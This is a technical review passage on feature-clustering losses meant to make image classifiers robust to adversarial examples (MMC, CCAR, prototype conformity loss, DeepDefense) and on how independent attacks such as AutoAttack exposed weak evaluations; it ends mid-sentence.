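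Cross-entropy has no such effect, because it depends only on the differences between logits. If the constants $b_j$ are zero, doubling the features of a correctly classified image doubles these differences and lowers the loss, so training pushes features outwards into emptier space. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, keeps this from continuing indefinitely.

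They find a second difference. For some variants of cross-entropy, the density depends on the number of images that share both a true class and a closest rival class, while under the MMC loss it depends on the number of images in each class. ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. That is about 1,300 images per class, but fewer than two on average for each pair of true and rival classes.

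But dense clusters, like widely spaced ones, do not guarantee robustness by themselves. Even for an image whose features lie exactly on its class centre, the nearest-prototype guarantee covers a budget of 8/255 only if the network's Lipschitz constant is below about 238. The MMC loss does not constrain this constant, so experiments must determine whether tighter clusters help.

### How MMC performed in its developers' tests

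Standard PGD is a poor test of an MMC network. Suppose there are ten classes and an image's features lie on the correct centre. The correct class has a score of 100, and every other class has a score of about −11. The softmax function then gives each wrong class a probability of about $e^{-111}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The cross-entropy gradient therefore vanishes, as in the rescaled networks that Croce and Hein described, but here the cause is the length of the centres.

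Pang and colleagues avoided this by using adaptive attacks on the MMC loss itself. Their untargeted PGD maximised the distance between the features and the centre of the correct class, and their targeted PGD minimised the distance to the centre of a chosen wrong class. They used the standard versions of these attacks on the other networks.

The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, as percentages. L-GM models each class as a Gaussian cluster whose position the network learns. MMLDA uses the same fixed centres as MMC, but trains with softmax and cross-entropy.

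| Training loss | Clean | Targeted, 10 steps | Targeted, 50 steps | Untargeted, 10 steps | Untargeted, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9 | ≤1 | ≤1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Center loss | 92.8 | ≤1 | ≤1 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| MMLDA | 92.4 | ≤1 | ≤1 | 16.5 | 9.7 |
| L-GM | 92.5 | 37.6 | 8.9 | 19.8 | 4.9 |
| MMC, random centres | 92.3 | 43.5 | 20.9 | 29.2 | 18.4 |
| MMC | 92.7 | 48.7 | 26.6 | 36.0 | 24.8 |

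MMC had the highest accuracy under every attack, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. It was 15 points more accurate than MMLDA under the 50-step untargeted attack, although both methods use the same centres, which suggests that the squared distance matters more than the position of the centres. Replacing the evenly spaced centres with random ones of the same length lowered MMC's accuracy by only about 6 points. Pang and colleagues take this as support for the density argument.

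Adversarial training still did much better against the 50-step untargeted attack. The two networks trained on adversarial examples with ordinary cross-entropy kept 47.8% and 53.9% accuracy, about twice as much as MMC, though their clean accuracies were only 83.7% and 80.9%.

When the targeted attack went from 10 to 50 steps, accuracy fell by 22 points for MMC and 29 for L-GM. Pang and colleagues also ran 100 and 200 steps and report that accuracy levelled off after 50. That rules out too few steps as the reason the attack didn't lower accuracy further, but an attack can also fail because it optimises the wrong objective.

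The untargeted objective has this weakness because features can move away from the correct centre without moving towards another class. In the three-class example, an attacker who pushes the features of a class 1 image from $(10, 0)$ to $(20, 0)$ raises the loss to 50, but the nearest centre is still $\mu_1$ and the label does not change. At the midpoint between $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, where the label is about to change, the loss is only 37.5. An attack that maximises this loss may therefore push the features in a direction that leaves the label unchanged.

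Results on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, fit this explanation. After 50 steps at 8/255, the 32-layer MMC network kept 21.9% accuracy under the untargeted attack but only 15.1% under the targeted one. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so a well-designed one should lower accuracy at least as much as a targeted attack.

In an appendix, Pang and colleagues recommend a better objective for making the network predict a wrong label. The attacker minimises the loss for the closest wrong class minus the loss for the correct class, which becomes negative exactly when the label flips. They used this objective only in the Carlini-Wagner attack, with 1,000 steps for each setting of the attack's trade-off constant, and measured the average Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to change the label.

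| Training | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| MMC | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Adversarial training, cross-entropy | 0.63–0.68 | 1.19–1.26 |

The perturbations needed to fool a network trained with MMC were more than twice as long as those needed after ordinary training, but only about a quarter as long as those needed after adversarial training.

Pang and colleagues also checked for gradient masking with SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient by querying the model with many small random changes. With 128 queries per estimate, ten steps of untargeted SPSA left MMC with 57% accuracy at 8/255. With 8,192 queries, accuracy fell to 37%, almost the same as under ten steps of white-box PGD. They conclude from this that the robustness is real. The result is good evidence that the white-box gradients were accurate, but SPSA used the same objective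 as PGD, so the test doesn't show whether that objective was a good one. Tramèr and colleagues later used a different objective against MMC, which was one of the thirteen defences they circumvented.

### More classes and deeper networks

Pang and colleagues also claim that MMC makes better use of deep networks than cross-entropy does. On CIFAR-10, increasing the depth from 32 to 110 layers raised the MMC network's accuracy under the 50-step untargeted attack from 24.8% to 31.4%, while the cross-entropy network's accuracy stayed at about 3%.

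The evidence on CIFAR-100 is weaker. The deeper network was more accurate than the shallower one under the 50-step targeted attack (23.7% against 15.1%) but less accurate under the untargeted one (16.5% against 21.9%). Each network's lower figure is the tighter upper bound on its robust accuracy, and this bound was only slightly higher for the deeper network (16.5% against 15.1%). Clean accuracy was 71.9% for the shallower network and 73.2% for the deeper one.

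Equal spacing may be a poor fit for a dataset like CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 groups of related classes, because MMC places two kinds of tree as far apart as a tree and a lorry. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that their centres treat the classes as unrelated, and they propose two alternatives. A hierarchical version would have 20 widely spaced group centres with five class centres close to each, and an elastic version would let each centre move from its preset position with a penalty for moving. They left both for future experiments.

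### Supervised contrastive learning with a margin

Contrastive losses compare pairs of images directly, without using centres. Supervised contrastive learning uses labels to decide which pairs in a batch belong together, then trains the network to make those pairs more similar than the rest. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Through Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Nayyem and Rakin (2024) combined it with cross-entropy and also tested a version with explicit margins.

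In the margin version, a small added network maps the features of each image to a vector $z$ of 64 numbers. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For image $i$, let $P(i)$ be the other images of its class in the batch, and $N(i)$ the images of other classes. The loss for that image is

$$\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \max\big(0,\ m_p - \cos(z_i, z_p)\big) + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{n \in N(i)} \max\big(0,\ \cos(z_i, z_n) - m_n\big)$$

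Wang and colleagues set $m_p = 0.5$ and $m_n = 0.1$, so the loss is zero once all feature vectors of the same class are within 60 degrees of each other and those of different classes are at least 84 degrees apart. This is much less strict than center loss or MMC, which keep pulling until every feature vector reaches its centre.

They tested an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 using only FGSM, with budgets of 0.01 to 0.03. A budget of 0.01 corresponds to fewer than three brightness levels out of 255.

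| Version | Budget | Cross-entropy baseline | With contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive, no data augmentation | 0.01 | 19.7% | 20.4% |
| Margin version | 0.02 | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| Baseline retrained with contrastive loss | 0.01 | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| Baseline retrained with contrastive loss | 0.03 | 8.2% | 7.1% |

Wang and colleagues present the first two rows as evidence that contrastive learning improves robustness. The gains amount to about 70 and 60 images in a test set of 10,000. Chance alone typically produces a difference of more than half a percentage point between two accuracies near 20% measured on separate samples of that size, and retraining a network usually adds further variation. They report no repeated runs to measure this variation. When they added the contrastive loss to an already trained baseline, accuracy under attack fell, which they suggest may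 be due to overfitting.

Even a large gain would have been hard to interpret, since a network can resist FGSM and still have no robustness against PGD. The experiment included no iterative or adaptive attack, so it can show only that FGSM became slightly less effective.

### Separate blocks of features for each class

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, take another approach, giving each class its own block of features. For an image of class $y$, CCAR penalises any activation outside the block of that class. If $O_y$ is the set of features outside the block, the penalty is

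$$L_{\text{CCAR}} = \frac{1}{|O_y|}\sum_{j \in O_y} f_j^2$$

and training minimises cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times this penalty, with $\lambda = 3$.

Suppose there are six features and three classes, and the second class owns the third and fourth features. An image of that class with features $(0.5, 0, 4, 3, 0, 1)$ has a penalty of $(0.25 + 1)/4 \approx 0.31$. The large values 4 and 3 add nothing to the penalty. CCAR therefore lets images differ within their class's block, so visually different kinds of image with the same label do not have to share a point. However, the blocks can be small. In a network with 512 final features and 100 classes, each class gets five features, and the penalty suppresses the remaining twelve for every image.

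Samanta and colleagues derive what they call certified robustness from this structure. They assume that the clean features $f$ lie entirely within the correct block and that each class's weight vector lies within its own block. A wrong class $k$ then has a score of zero. To change the label to $k$, a perturbation $\delta$ of the features has to satisfy $(w_k - w_y)^\top\delta > w_y^\top f$, which is impossible if

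$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{w_y^\top f}{\|w_y - w_k\|_2}$$

The derivation is correct, but $\delta$ is a change to the features, and CCAR does not limit how far a small change in the pixels can move the features.

Samanta and colleagues' attacks confirm that this gap matters. They trained 18-layer networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked them with FGSM at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and with 20-step PGD. Neither attack was adaptive. CCAR consistently beat the cross-entropy baseline against FGSM and random noise, but performed about the same against PGD. They conclude that the new geometry does not resist iterative optimisation, although their abstract claims that it "naturally filters noise and adversarial perturbations".

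The advantage under FGSM may not come from the geometry either. CCAR's developers trained the networks for these tests with 40% of the training labels replaced by random ones, and CCAR copes with wrong labels much better than cross-entropy does. At this noise level, a linear classifier trained on CCAR's features reached 80.5% accuracy on unmodified ImageNet-100 images, compared with 76.2% for the baseline. A network that starts about four points ahead can stay ahead under a weak attack without being harder to fool. The developers report no attacks on networks trained with correct labels.

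CCAR changed the features as intended. On CIFAR-100, the ratio of between-class to within-class variation was 2.44, compared with 0.77 for cross-entropy. On ImageNet-100, the class clusters were generally tighter than the baseline's, but this brought no measurable protection against 20 steps of ordinary PGD.

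## Supervising several layers: the prototype conformity loss and later methods

Center loss, MMC and CCAR all act on the final features, but a perturbation passes through every earlier layer before it reaches them. Deep supervision applies a loss at those layers too.

Supervising several layers began as a way to make deep networks easier to train and more accurate, not to make them resist attack. In *Deeply-Supervised Nets* (2014), Lee, Xie and colleagues attached a classifier to each hidden layer and added their losses to the output loss. In ordinary training, an early layer learns only from a gradient that has passed back through all the later layers, and this gradient can shrink on the way. If each of 100 layers reduces it by 10%, less than 0.003% remains. A loss attached directly to the early layer avoids this. Lee and colleagues also wanted the hidden features to separate the classes,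 so that the later layers would receive better input.

Mustafa and colleagues turned deep supervision into a defence by combining it with a clustering loss. They argue that images that look different should be far apart at every layer of the network. This does not follow from how a network classifies, because the label depends only on the final features. Separation at an earlier layer helps only if it makes the final features harder to move. It might do so by letting later layers stretch distances less, but the earlier layers may have had to stretch them more to create the separation.

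### The prototype conformity loss

Each class $j$ has a prototype $w_j$, which training adjusts along with the network's weights. For an image with features $f$ and true class $y$, out of $k$ classes, the prototype conformity loss is

$$L_{\text{PC}} = \|f - w_y\|_2 - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne y}\Big(\|f - w_j\|_2 + \|w_y - w_j\|_2\Big)$$

The first term pulls the features towards the prototype of their own class, the second pushes them away from the other prototypes, and the third pushes the prototypes away from each other. Center loss has only the first term, in squared form, and relies on cross-entropy to keep the classes apart. MMC fixes its centres in advance, so the third term is unnecessary.

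Take three classes with prototypes $w_1 = (0, 0)$, $w_2 = (3, 4)$ and $w_3 = (3, -4)$, and an image of the first class with features $(3, 0)$. The features are 3 away from the correct prototype and 4 away from each wrong one, and the correct prototype is 5 away from each wrong one. The loss is

$$3 - \tfrac{1}{2}(4 + 5 + 4 + 5) = -6$$

Moving the features onto the correct prototype lowers the loss to $-10$, and no other position gives a lower value while the prototypes are fixed. By the triangle inequality, moving the features a distance $r$ away from $w_y$ adds $r$ to the first term and at most $r$ to the average distance from the wrong prototypes. The loss therefore forms clusters when the prototypes are fixed.

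### A loss with no lower limit

The prototypes are not fixed, however. If training multiplies all the features and prototypes by a factor $s$, every distance in the formula grows by the same factor, and

$$L_{\text{PC}}(sf, sw) = s\,L_{\text{PC}}(f, w)$$

In the example, scaling by 10 changes the loss from $-6$ to $-60$, although the arrangement of the classes is the same. Scaling up lowers the loss without limit whenever the loss is negative, which it is for almost any arrangement. The triangle inequality gives $\|f - w_y\| \le \|f - w_j\| + \|w_y - w_j\|$ for every wrong class $j$, and averaging over the wrong classes shows that the loss is never positive. It is zero only if every wrong prototype lies on the line segment between the features and the correct prototype.

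Adding cross-entropy does not prevent this. The network can multiply its final features by $s$ and divide the weights of its classification layer by $s$, which leaves the logits and the cross-entropy unchanged while the prototype loss keeps falling. A penalty on large weights would oppose this growth in the features, but the printed training algorithm does not include one. In practice, training ends after a fixed number of passes through the data, so the loss stays finite.

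Growth in scale does not make the network any more robust, but it can stall an attack on cross-entropy if the logits grow too.

In a journal version, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, in *Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense*, replaced all the distances in the formula with squared distances. This changes the loss more than it appears to. The squared length of $f$ occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and the gradient becomes

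$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{PC}}}{\partial f} = 2\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne y} w_j - w_y\right)$$

The gradient no longer depends on the features, so every image of a class gets the same push away from the average of the wrong prototypes. In the example, the squared loss falls from $-32$ at $(3, 0)$ to $-50$ at the correct prototype, and then to $-68$ at $(-3, 0)$, on the far side. It keeps falling as the features move past the prototype, even if all the prototypes are fixed. Because two images of the same class get identical pushes, the loss does nothing to bring them closer together.

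The squared loss therefore separates classes but does not by itself make them compact, although it was meant to do both. The conference and journal versions give different formulas for the loss but report identical CIFAR-10 accuracies for the defence. Both presumably report results from the same trained networks, in which case at most one of the formulas describes how those networks were trained.

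### Branches and training stages

For CIFAR-10, Mustafa and colleagues used ResNet-110, a 110-layer convolutional network. They count its three groups of twelve blocks as layers 2 to 4, and apply the prototype loss in three places:

- after layer 3, where an auxiliary branch averages each channel over the whole image and maps the averages to 512 features;
- after layer 4, where the loss acts on the channel averages directly;
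- on layer 5, a fully connected layer with 1,024 features that feeds the classifier.

Each place where the loss is applied has its own set of prototypes. Averaging the activations over positions makes the loss manageable, but the layers after layer 3 receive the full activation map. An attacker can therefore change the map a good deal without changing the averages much. The branch after layer 3 is also not used for classification, so its weights and prototypes can grow together and lower the loss without affecting any prediction.

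Training starts with 200 epochs (passes through the training set) of cross-entropy alone, which speeds up the formation of clusters, according to the instructions for the released code. It then continues for 300 epochs with the joint loss. At each step, the algorithm adds the prototype losses of the supervised layers to the cross-entropy, updates the network's weights, and then updates the prototypes. The paper's text also describes a separate cross-entropy loss at each supervised layer, but the algorithm and the network diagram have only the one at the output. The journal version adds a weight $\tau$ on the prototype losses.

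In an optional last stage, the network trains on both clean images and adversarial examples made with FGSM or PGD, using perturbation budgets drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.05. Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, trained on perturbed images only.

### Reported robustness on CIFAR-10

Mustafa and colleagues attacked the networks at a budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255, and ran PGD for ten steps. For the last column of the table, they made the adversarial examples on an ordinarily trained VGG-19, an older type of convolutional network, and transferred them to the networks being tested.

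| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.80% | 21.4% | 0.01% | 29.1% |
| Prototype loss | 90.45% | 67.7% | 27.2% | 76.4% |
| Prototype loss and FGSM examples | 91.28% | 75.8% | 42.5% | 84.5% |
| Prototype loss and PGD examples | 91.89% | 74.9% | 46.7% | 88.8% |

An increase from almost nothing to 27.2% without training on adversarial examples would be a large effect. It is similar to MMC's result under a comparable attack, but still well short of adversarial training. In the developers' comparison at a budget of 0.02, the prototype loss alone kept 39.3% accuracy under PGD, compared with 48.5% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Versions that combined the prototype loss with adversarial training did better, reaching 50.6% when trained on FGSM examples and 58.5% when trained on PGD examples.

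Neither result isolates the effect of the prototype loss, because there is no result for the same ResNet-110 trained on the same adversarial examples without it. The advantage over Mądry and colleagues may therefore come from the architecture, the training schedule, or a weakness in the attack.

The clean accuracies are also a reason for suspicion. Adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy by several points, but here it raised clean accuracy from 90.45% to 91.89%, above that of the undefended network. The added examples may have been too weak to make the network much more robust. The printed algorithm doesn't show how strong they were, because its line for PGD only clips the clean image to within $\epsilon$ of itself, which leaves the image unchanged. This line is presumably shorthand for the full attack.

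The journal version adds an MNIST comparison missing from the conference paper. At a budget of 0.15, adversarial training with Mądry and colleagues' method kept 93.7% accuracy under PGD. The prototype loss kept 62.5% on its own and 80.2% when PGD examples were added to training. The journal version still contains the claim that the method outperforms all existing defences by a large margin.

### The effect of supervising more layers

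The case for deep supervision depends on an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. Mustafa and colleagues applied the prototype loss at different layers of the CIFAR-10 network, without adversarial examples.

| Supervised layers | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.80% | 21.40% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 74.30% | 23.71% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 81.92% | 30.96% | 8.04% |
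| 3 | 88.75% | 33.74% | 10.47% |
| 4 | 90.51% | 39.90% | 11.90% |
| 5 | 91.11% | 47.02% | 13.56% |
| 4 and 5 | 90.63% | 55.36% | 20.70% |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 90.45% | 67.71% | 27.23% |

Supervising the first layer lowers clean accuracy by 16 points and gives no robustness to PGD. Early layers detect edges and colours that many classes share, so forcing their features into class clusters probably destroys information that later layers need. The loss works best at the last feature layer, and each additional layer adds about seven points.

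Something other than the extra depth may explain those seven points. Each added layer brings another copy of a loss that rewards large features, so the total pressure to separate or enlarge them increases. A fair control would give the single loss at layer 5 two or three times the weight. Another would apply ordinary cross-entropy at all three layers, to test whether any kind of deep supervision has this effect. The journal version describes such a network, but its "Softmax" results are for the baseline without deep supervision.

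The ablation also gives only one number per network, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between runs. Mustafa and colleagues released their code with a second set of CIFAR-10 accuracies for the prototype loss: 89.55% clean, 55.76% under FGSM and 31.10% under PGD. The FGSM figure is 12 points below the published one, and the PGD figure is 4 points above it. Differences in the attack settings may explain part of this discrepancy.

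### Tests for gradient masking

Mustafa and colleagues knew the work of Athalye and colleagues, so they checked their defence for three of the signs of gradient masking and found none. PGD did more damage than FGSM, white-box attacks did more damage than transferred ones, and accuracy fell as the perturbation budget grew, eventually to zero. They conclude that the defence does not mask gradients.

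The second test was easy to pass because none of the source networks was an independently trained copy of the defended network. Adversarial examples transfer poorly between networks that differ in both architecture and training, as Mądry and colleagues found for their own model. Examples from the most damaging source, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, left the defence with 71.7% accuracy. The developers ran no black-box attack that queries the defended model directly.

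In the first test by Mustafa and colleagues, accuracy was 67.7% under FGSM and 27.2% under PGD, a gap of 40 points. For the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the gap between FGSM and 20-step PGD was about 10 points. One large step does nearly as well as many small ones when the gradient keeps roughly the same direction throughout the perturbation budget. A gap of 40 points suggests that the direction changes a lot, so ten steps may well be too few. Mustafa and colleagues report no PGD run with more steps, which would be the simplest check on whether the attack had converged.

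The steps may also have been too short. The conference paper gives a step length of $\epsilon/10$, so ten steps can move a pixel value by at most $\epsilon$, but PGD starts from a random point in a range $2\epsilon$ wide. If a value starts at $-\epsilon/2$ and the loss is highest at $+\epsilon$, the attack can reach only $+\epsilon/2$. The journal version gives a step length of $\epsilon/4$, which would remove this problem, but it reports the same accuracies.

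The Carlini-Wagner attack did run for 1,000 steps, and the network still classified 37.3% of the images correctly. But this attack doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, and with enough weight on changing the label it should fool the network on every image. Either the weight was too low or the optimisation failed, so the accuracy is little evidence of robustness to perturbations of up to 0.03.

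The developers also tried an adaptive attack that uses the learned prototypes to raise the prototype loss together with the cross-entropy. Accuracy under PGD hardly changed, falling from 27.2% to 27.09% for the prototype loss alone and from 46.7% to 44.75% for the version with PGD examples. This is better evidence than the standard attack, since the gradient of a distance does not vanish when the network becomes very confident. If vanishing cross-entropy gradients had been the only obstacle, the joint attack should have overcome it.

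But it still took only ten steps, and its objective is poorly chosen because it pulls the features towards all nine wrong prototypes equally, when changing the label requires reaching only one. An attack on the nearest wrong class, or the feature-matching attack that Tramèr and colleagues recommend, would have tested the claim of separation more directly. When Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the defence, they found almost none of the reported robustness.

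### Other clustering losses at the same layers

In the main experiment they added for the journal version, Mustafa and colleagues kept the three supervised layers but changed the loss. Besides center loss, they tried two losses that compare images with each other. Contrastive loss pulls two images of the same class together and pushes two images of different classes apart until they are a set distance $m$ from each other. Triplet loss takes three images and requires the first to be closer, by a margin $m$, to an image of its own class than to an image of another class.

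These are the results of ten-step PGD at 8/255:

| Loss at the supervised layers | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 86.29% | 6.93% | 67.8% | 6.1% |
| Contrastive | 86.9% | 24.5% | 67.1% | 9.0% |
| Triplet | 89.75% | 25.51% | 68.1% | 9.1% |
| Prototype conformity | 90.45% | 27.2% | 71.9% | 25.9% |

Supervising three layers with center loss brought at most a small improvement over the 4.4% that Pang and colleagues had measured for center loss on the last layer of a smaller network. On CIFAR-10, the losses that explicitly push classes apart did much better, and the choice among them hardly mattered.

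On CIFAR-100, training with the prototype loss gave almost three times the accuracy of the next best loss. Mustafa and colleagues attribute this to its contrastive terms, but contrastive and triplet loss have such terms as well. A clearer difference is that the prototype loss is the only one in the comparison without a lower limit. It keeps rewarding larger distances between classes, while contrastive and triplet loss stop at zero once the classes are far enough apart. The higher accuracy could mean that the prototype loss separated the 100 classes better, or that it enlarged the features enough to hinder a ten-step attack, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

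The prototype loss required less computation than the pairwise losses because it compares each image with a fixed number of prototypes. Training with it for 300 epochs took about 8.6 hours, compared with 15.3 hours for 400 epochs with triplet loss and 1.2 hours for ordinary training.

Mustafa and colleagues also plotted the final features at intervals during training. The prototypes move steadily further apart, and according to the caption this results in "a guaranteed robustness against adversarial attacks". But the guarantee in their margin proposition also depends on how far an attacker can move the features, which the plots do not show.

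### Training one layer at a time towards a target ratio

A later method avoids the scaling problem by using a ratio. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, train a network one layer at a time with the loss

$$L = \left|\frac{d_F}{d_B} - \alpha\right| + \beta L_{\text{CE}}$$

where $d_F$ measures the squared distances between features of images from different classes, $d_B$ does the same for images of the same class, and $\alpha$ is a target for their ratio. Multiplying all the features by ten multiplies both distances by 100, so the ratio stays the same. And since the loss is lowest when the ratio equals $\alpha$, it does not push the classes apart forever.

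Ren and colleagues set a mild target, describing $\alpha$ as slightly above one and using 1.1 in an experiment with two handwritten digits. At that value, images of different classes are typically only about 5% further apart than images of the same class, whereas MMC aims for tight clusters. The meaning of $\alpha$ for more than two classes is unclear, because the general formula adds up the distances over all pairs, while the text refers to means. With ten equally common classes, there are about nine times as many pairs from different classes as from the same class, so sums and means need very different targets.

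To train a layer, Ren and colleagues freeze all the earlier ones and attach a temporary classifier with fixed random weights. They train the layer to produce features that this classifier labels correctly and that keep the distance ratio near its target. They then discard the classifier, freeze the layer and move on to the next. After the last hidden layer, they train a final classifier on its features. This is the most extreme form of deep supervision, because no error signal passes from one hidden layer back to another.

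They used FGSM and random noise to attack networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, on MNIST and on a version of CIFAR-10 reduced to 28 × 28 greyscale images. Over ten runs, accuracy fell more slowly for classifiers that took the deeper layers as input. It also fell more slowly than for a comparable network trained by ordinary backpropagation.

These tests are too weak to establish robustness, since neither attack is iterative. The network also uses tanh activations, whose gradients nearly vanish for large inputs. Gradients from a deeper layer pass through more of these activations, so that layer's apparent advantage may come partly from a less accurate gradient. Testing this would require PGD with many steps or an attack that uses no gradients.

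Ren and colleagues attribute the robustness to smooth representations, in which similar inputs give similar features. They computed the variance of the features along each principal direction and ranked the directions from largest variance to smallest. In the lower part of the ranking, the variance falls off faster in their networks than in those trained by backpropagation. They interpret a fast decline as a sign of smoothness and note that recordings from mouse visual cortex show a comparable pattern. But this variance measures how the features of different images spread out, so it does not show how far the features of one image move under a small perturbation.

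The paper's theory is narrower than its title suggests. It predicts the test error and distance ratio of a network with one hidden layer that distinguishes zeros from ones. The predicted ratio was slightly above the target and agreed reasonably well with experiments. The clusters remained visible after an FGSM attack, though the boundary between them became crowded.

### Aligning gradients with features

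Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, kept the idea of regularising several layers but gave up class clusters. Their loss concerns the direction of the gradient. For the features $F_i$ at layer $i$, they compute the cosine of the angle between the features and the gradient of the task loss with respect to them:

$$\mathrm{GFA}_i = \frac{\langle \nabla_{F_i} L_{\text{task}},\, F_i\rangle}{\|\nabla_{F_i} L_{\text{task}}\|\,\|F_i\|}$$

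and train the network to minimise

$$L_{\text{task}} + \sum_i \beta_i\,(1 - \mathrm{GFA}_i)$$

The penalty vanishes when the gradient points in the same direction as the features. For the input layer, Lin and colleagues argue that if the gradient is parallel to the image $x$, a small perturbation at right angles to $x$ does not change the loss, to a first approximation. A perturbation parallel to $x$ only makes the image more or less intense, which they expect the network to cope with, so neither kind should do much harm.

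This argument is weak because the attacker can choose any direction, and alignment changes the gradient's direction without making it smaller. Suppose the image has two pixels, $x = (3, 4)$, the gradient has length 1, and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.1. If the gradient is parallel to the image, it equals $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the attacker adds $(0.1, 0.1)$, which raises the loss by about 0.14. If the gradient is at right angles to the image, it equals $(0.8, -0.6)$, and the attacker adds $(0.1, -0.1)$, which also raises the loss by about 0.14.

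It may also turn the gradient away from the directions that change the label, a form of gradient masking. Lin and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that their method "forces adversarial perturbations to move in space that are naturally less effective". Gradient masking weakens attacks that follow the gradient, but it does not affect an attacker who finds another way to the decision boundary.

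The alignment is much weaker on new images. In networks with the penalty on the first three layers, the cosine between the gradient and the features was about 0.94 on training images and between 0.52 and 0.54 on test images. A cosine of 0.54 corresponds to an angle of 57 degrees, so the gradient's component perpendicular to the features is larger than its component along them. The argument requires the perpendicular component to be zero.

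Lin and colleagues tested small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged each result over five training runs. They attacked only images that all the compared networks classified correctly, and they don't give the perturbation budget in their table, so the accuracies can't be compared with other results at 8/255. APGD is a version of PGD from AutoAttack that adjusts its step size automatically, and targeted APGD tries to push images into particular wrong classes. Square is a black-box attack that changes random square patches of the image.

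| Attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | First layer aligned | Three layers aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.42% | 53.17% | 77.21% | 77.86% |
| PGD | 8.28% | 24.62% | 73.17% | 74.57% |
| APGD | 0.12% | 42.52% | 55.41% | 57.82% |
| Square | 8.13% | 27.9% | 54.34% | 57.25% |
| Targeted APGD | 0.0% | 28.04% | 21.53% | 19.35% |
| AutoAttack | 86.34% | 87.53% | 86.36% | 86.54% |

The abstract emphasises the FGSM and APGD results, where DeepDefense beats adversarial training by about 25 and 15 points. Under targeted APGD, however, DeepDefense's accuracy drops to 19.35%, about 9 points below that of adversarial training, so most of the images that survived ordinary PGD were not robust. The paper mentions targeted APGD as an exception to the general pattern, but the lowest accuracy limits the claim of robustness.

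The AutoAttack row can't be right. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks, including targeted APGD. With the same budget, accuracy under AutoAttack can't be higher than accuracy under targeted APGD, yet the table gives 86.34% for an undefended network that targeted APGD reduces to zero. Either AutoAttack did not run properly or it used a much smaller budget.

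DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and according to the abstract, it needs perturbations 20 to 30 times as large to fool networks trained with DeepDefense. This does not rule out much shorter perturbations in other directions, because DeepFool follows gradients, and Lin and colleagues explain that alignment makes it search in the most robust direction. A single-pixel attack that doesn't use gradients was about equally effective against all the networks, and Lin and colleagues concede that methods like theirs probably give little protection against gradient-free attacks. The Square results go against that concession, since DeepDefense did much better than adversarial training there.

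Aligning three layers instead of one raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points against most attacks. It lowered accuracy by 2 points under targeted APGD, but that difference is well within the variation between training runs.

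## Independent attacks on the published defences

Most of the accuracies reported for these losses come from their own developers. In 2020, two other groups tested the best-known losses. Croce and Hein attacked two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with the prototype conformity loss and the other with MMC, at a budget of 8/255. The reported robust accuracies were 32.32% and 31.4%, respectively, but fell to 0.28% and 0.00% under AutoAttack. Tramèr and colleagues also broke MMC, using an attack designed for it.

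The first network had seemed robust mainly because PGD used an unsuitable step size, and the second because PGD maximised an unsuitable loss.

### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so the result does not depend on how well a tester tunes the attacks. Two of its four attacks use APGD, a version of PGD that sets its step length automatically.

Ordinary PGD uses the same step length throughout. Long steps can jump over a peak in the loss, while short ones may never get far from the starting point. APGD starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, long enough to carry a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other, and shortens them when progress stalls. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step length if either of these conditions holds:

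- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step length did not change at the last check, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

Each time APGD halves its step size, it restarts from the point with the highest loss so far. At a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16 brightness levels and falls to one after four halvings.

Setting the step length automatically makes little difference on most models. Croce and Hein compared APGD, which does this, with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models, using the cross-entropy loss. The models' average accuracy was 54.84% under the fixed-step version that most often did best, and 54.00% under APGD.

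One of the two APGD attacks raises the cross-entropy. The other raises a loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid vanishing gradients, the difference-of-logits ratio:

$$\text{ratio loss} = \frac{r - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $r$ is the largest logit among the wrong classes, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. The ratio lies between −1 and 0 when the network classifies the image correctly, and becomes positive when a wrong class has the largest logit.

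Suppose a network gives four classes the logits 0, −200, −205 and −210, and the first class is correct. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

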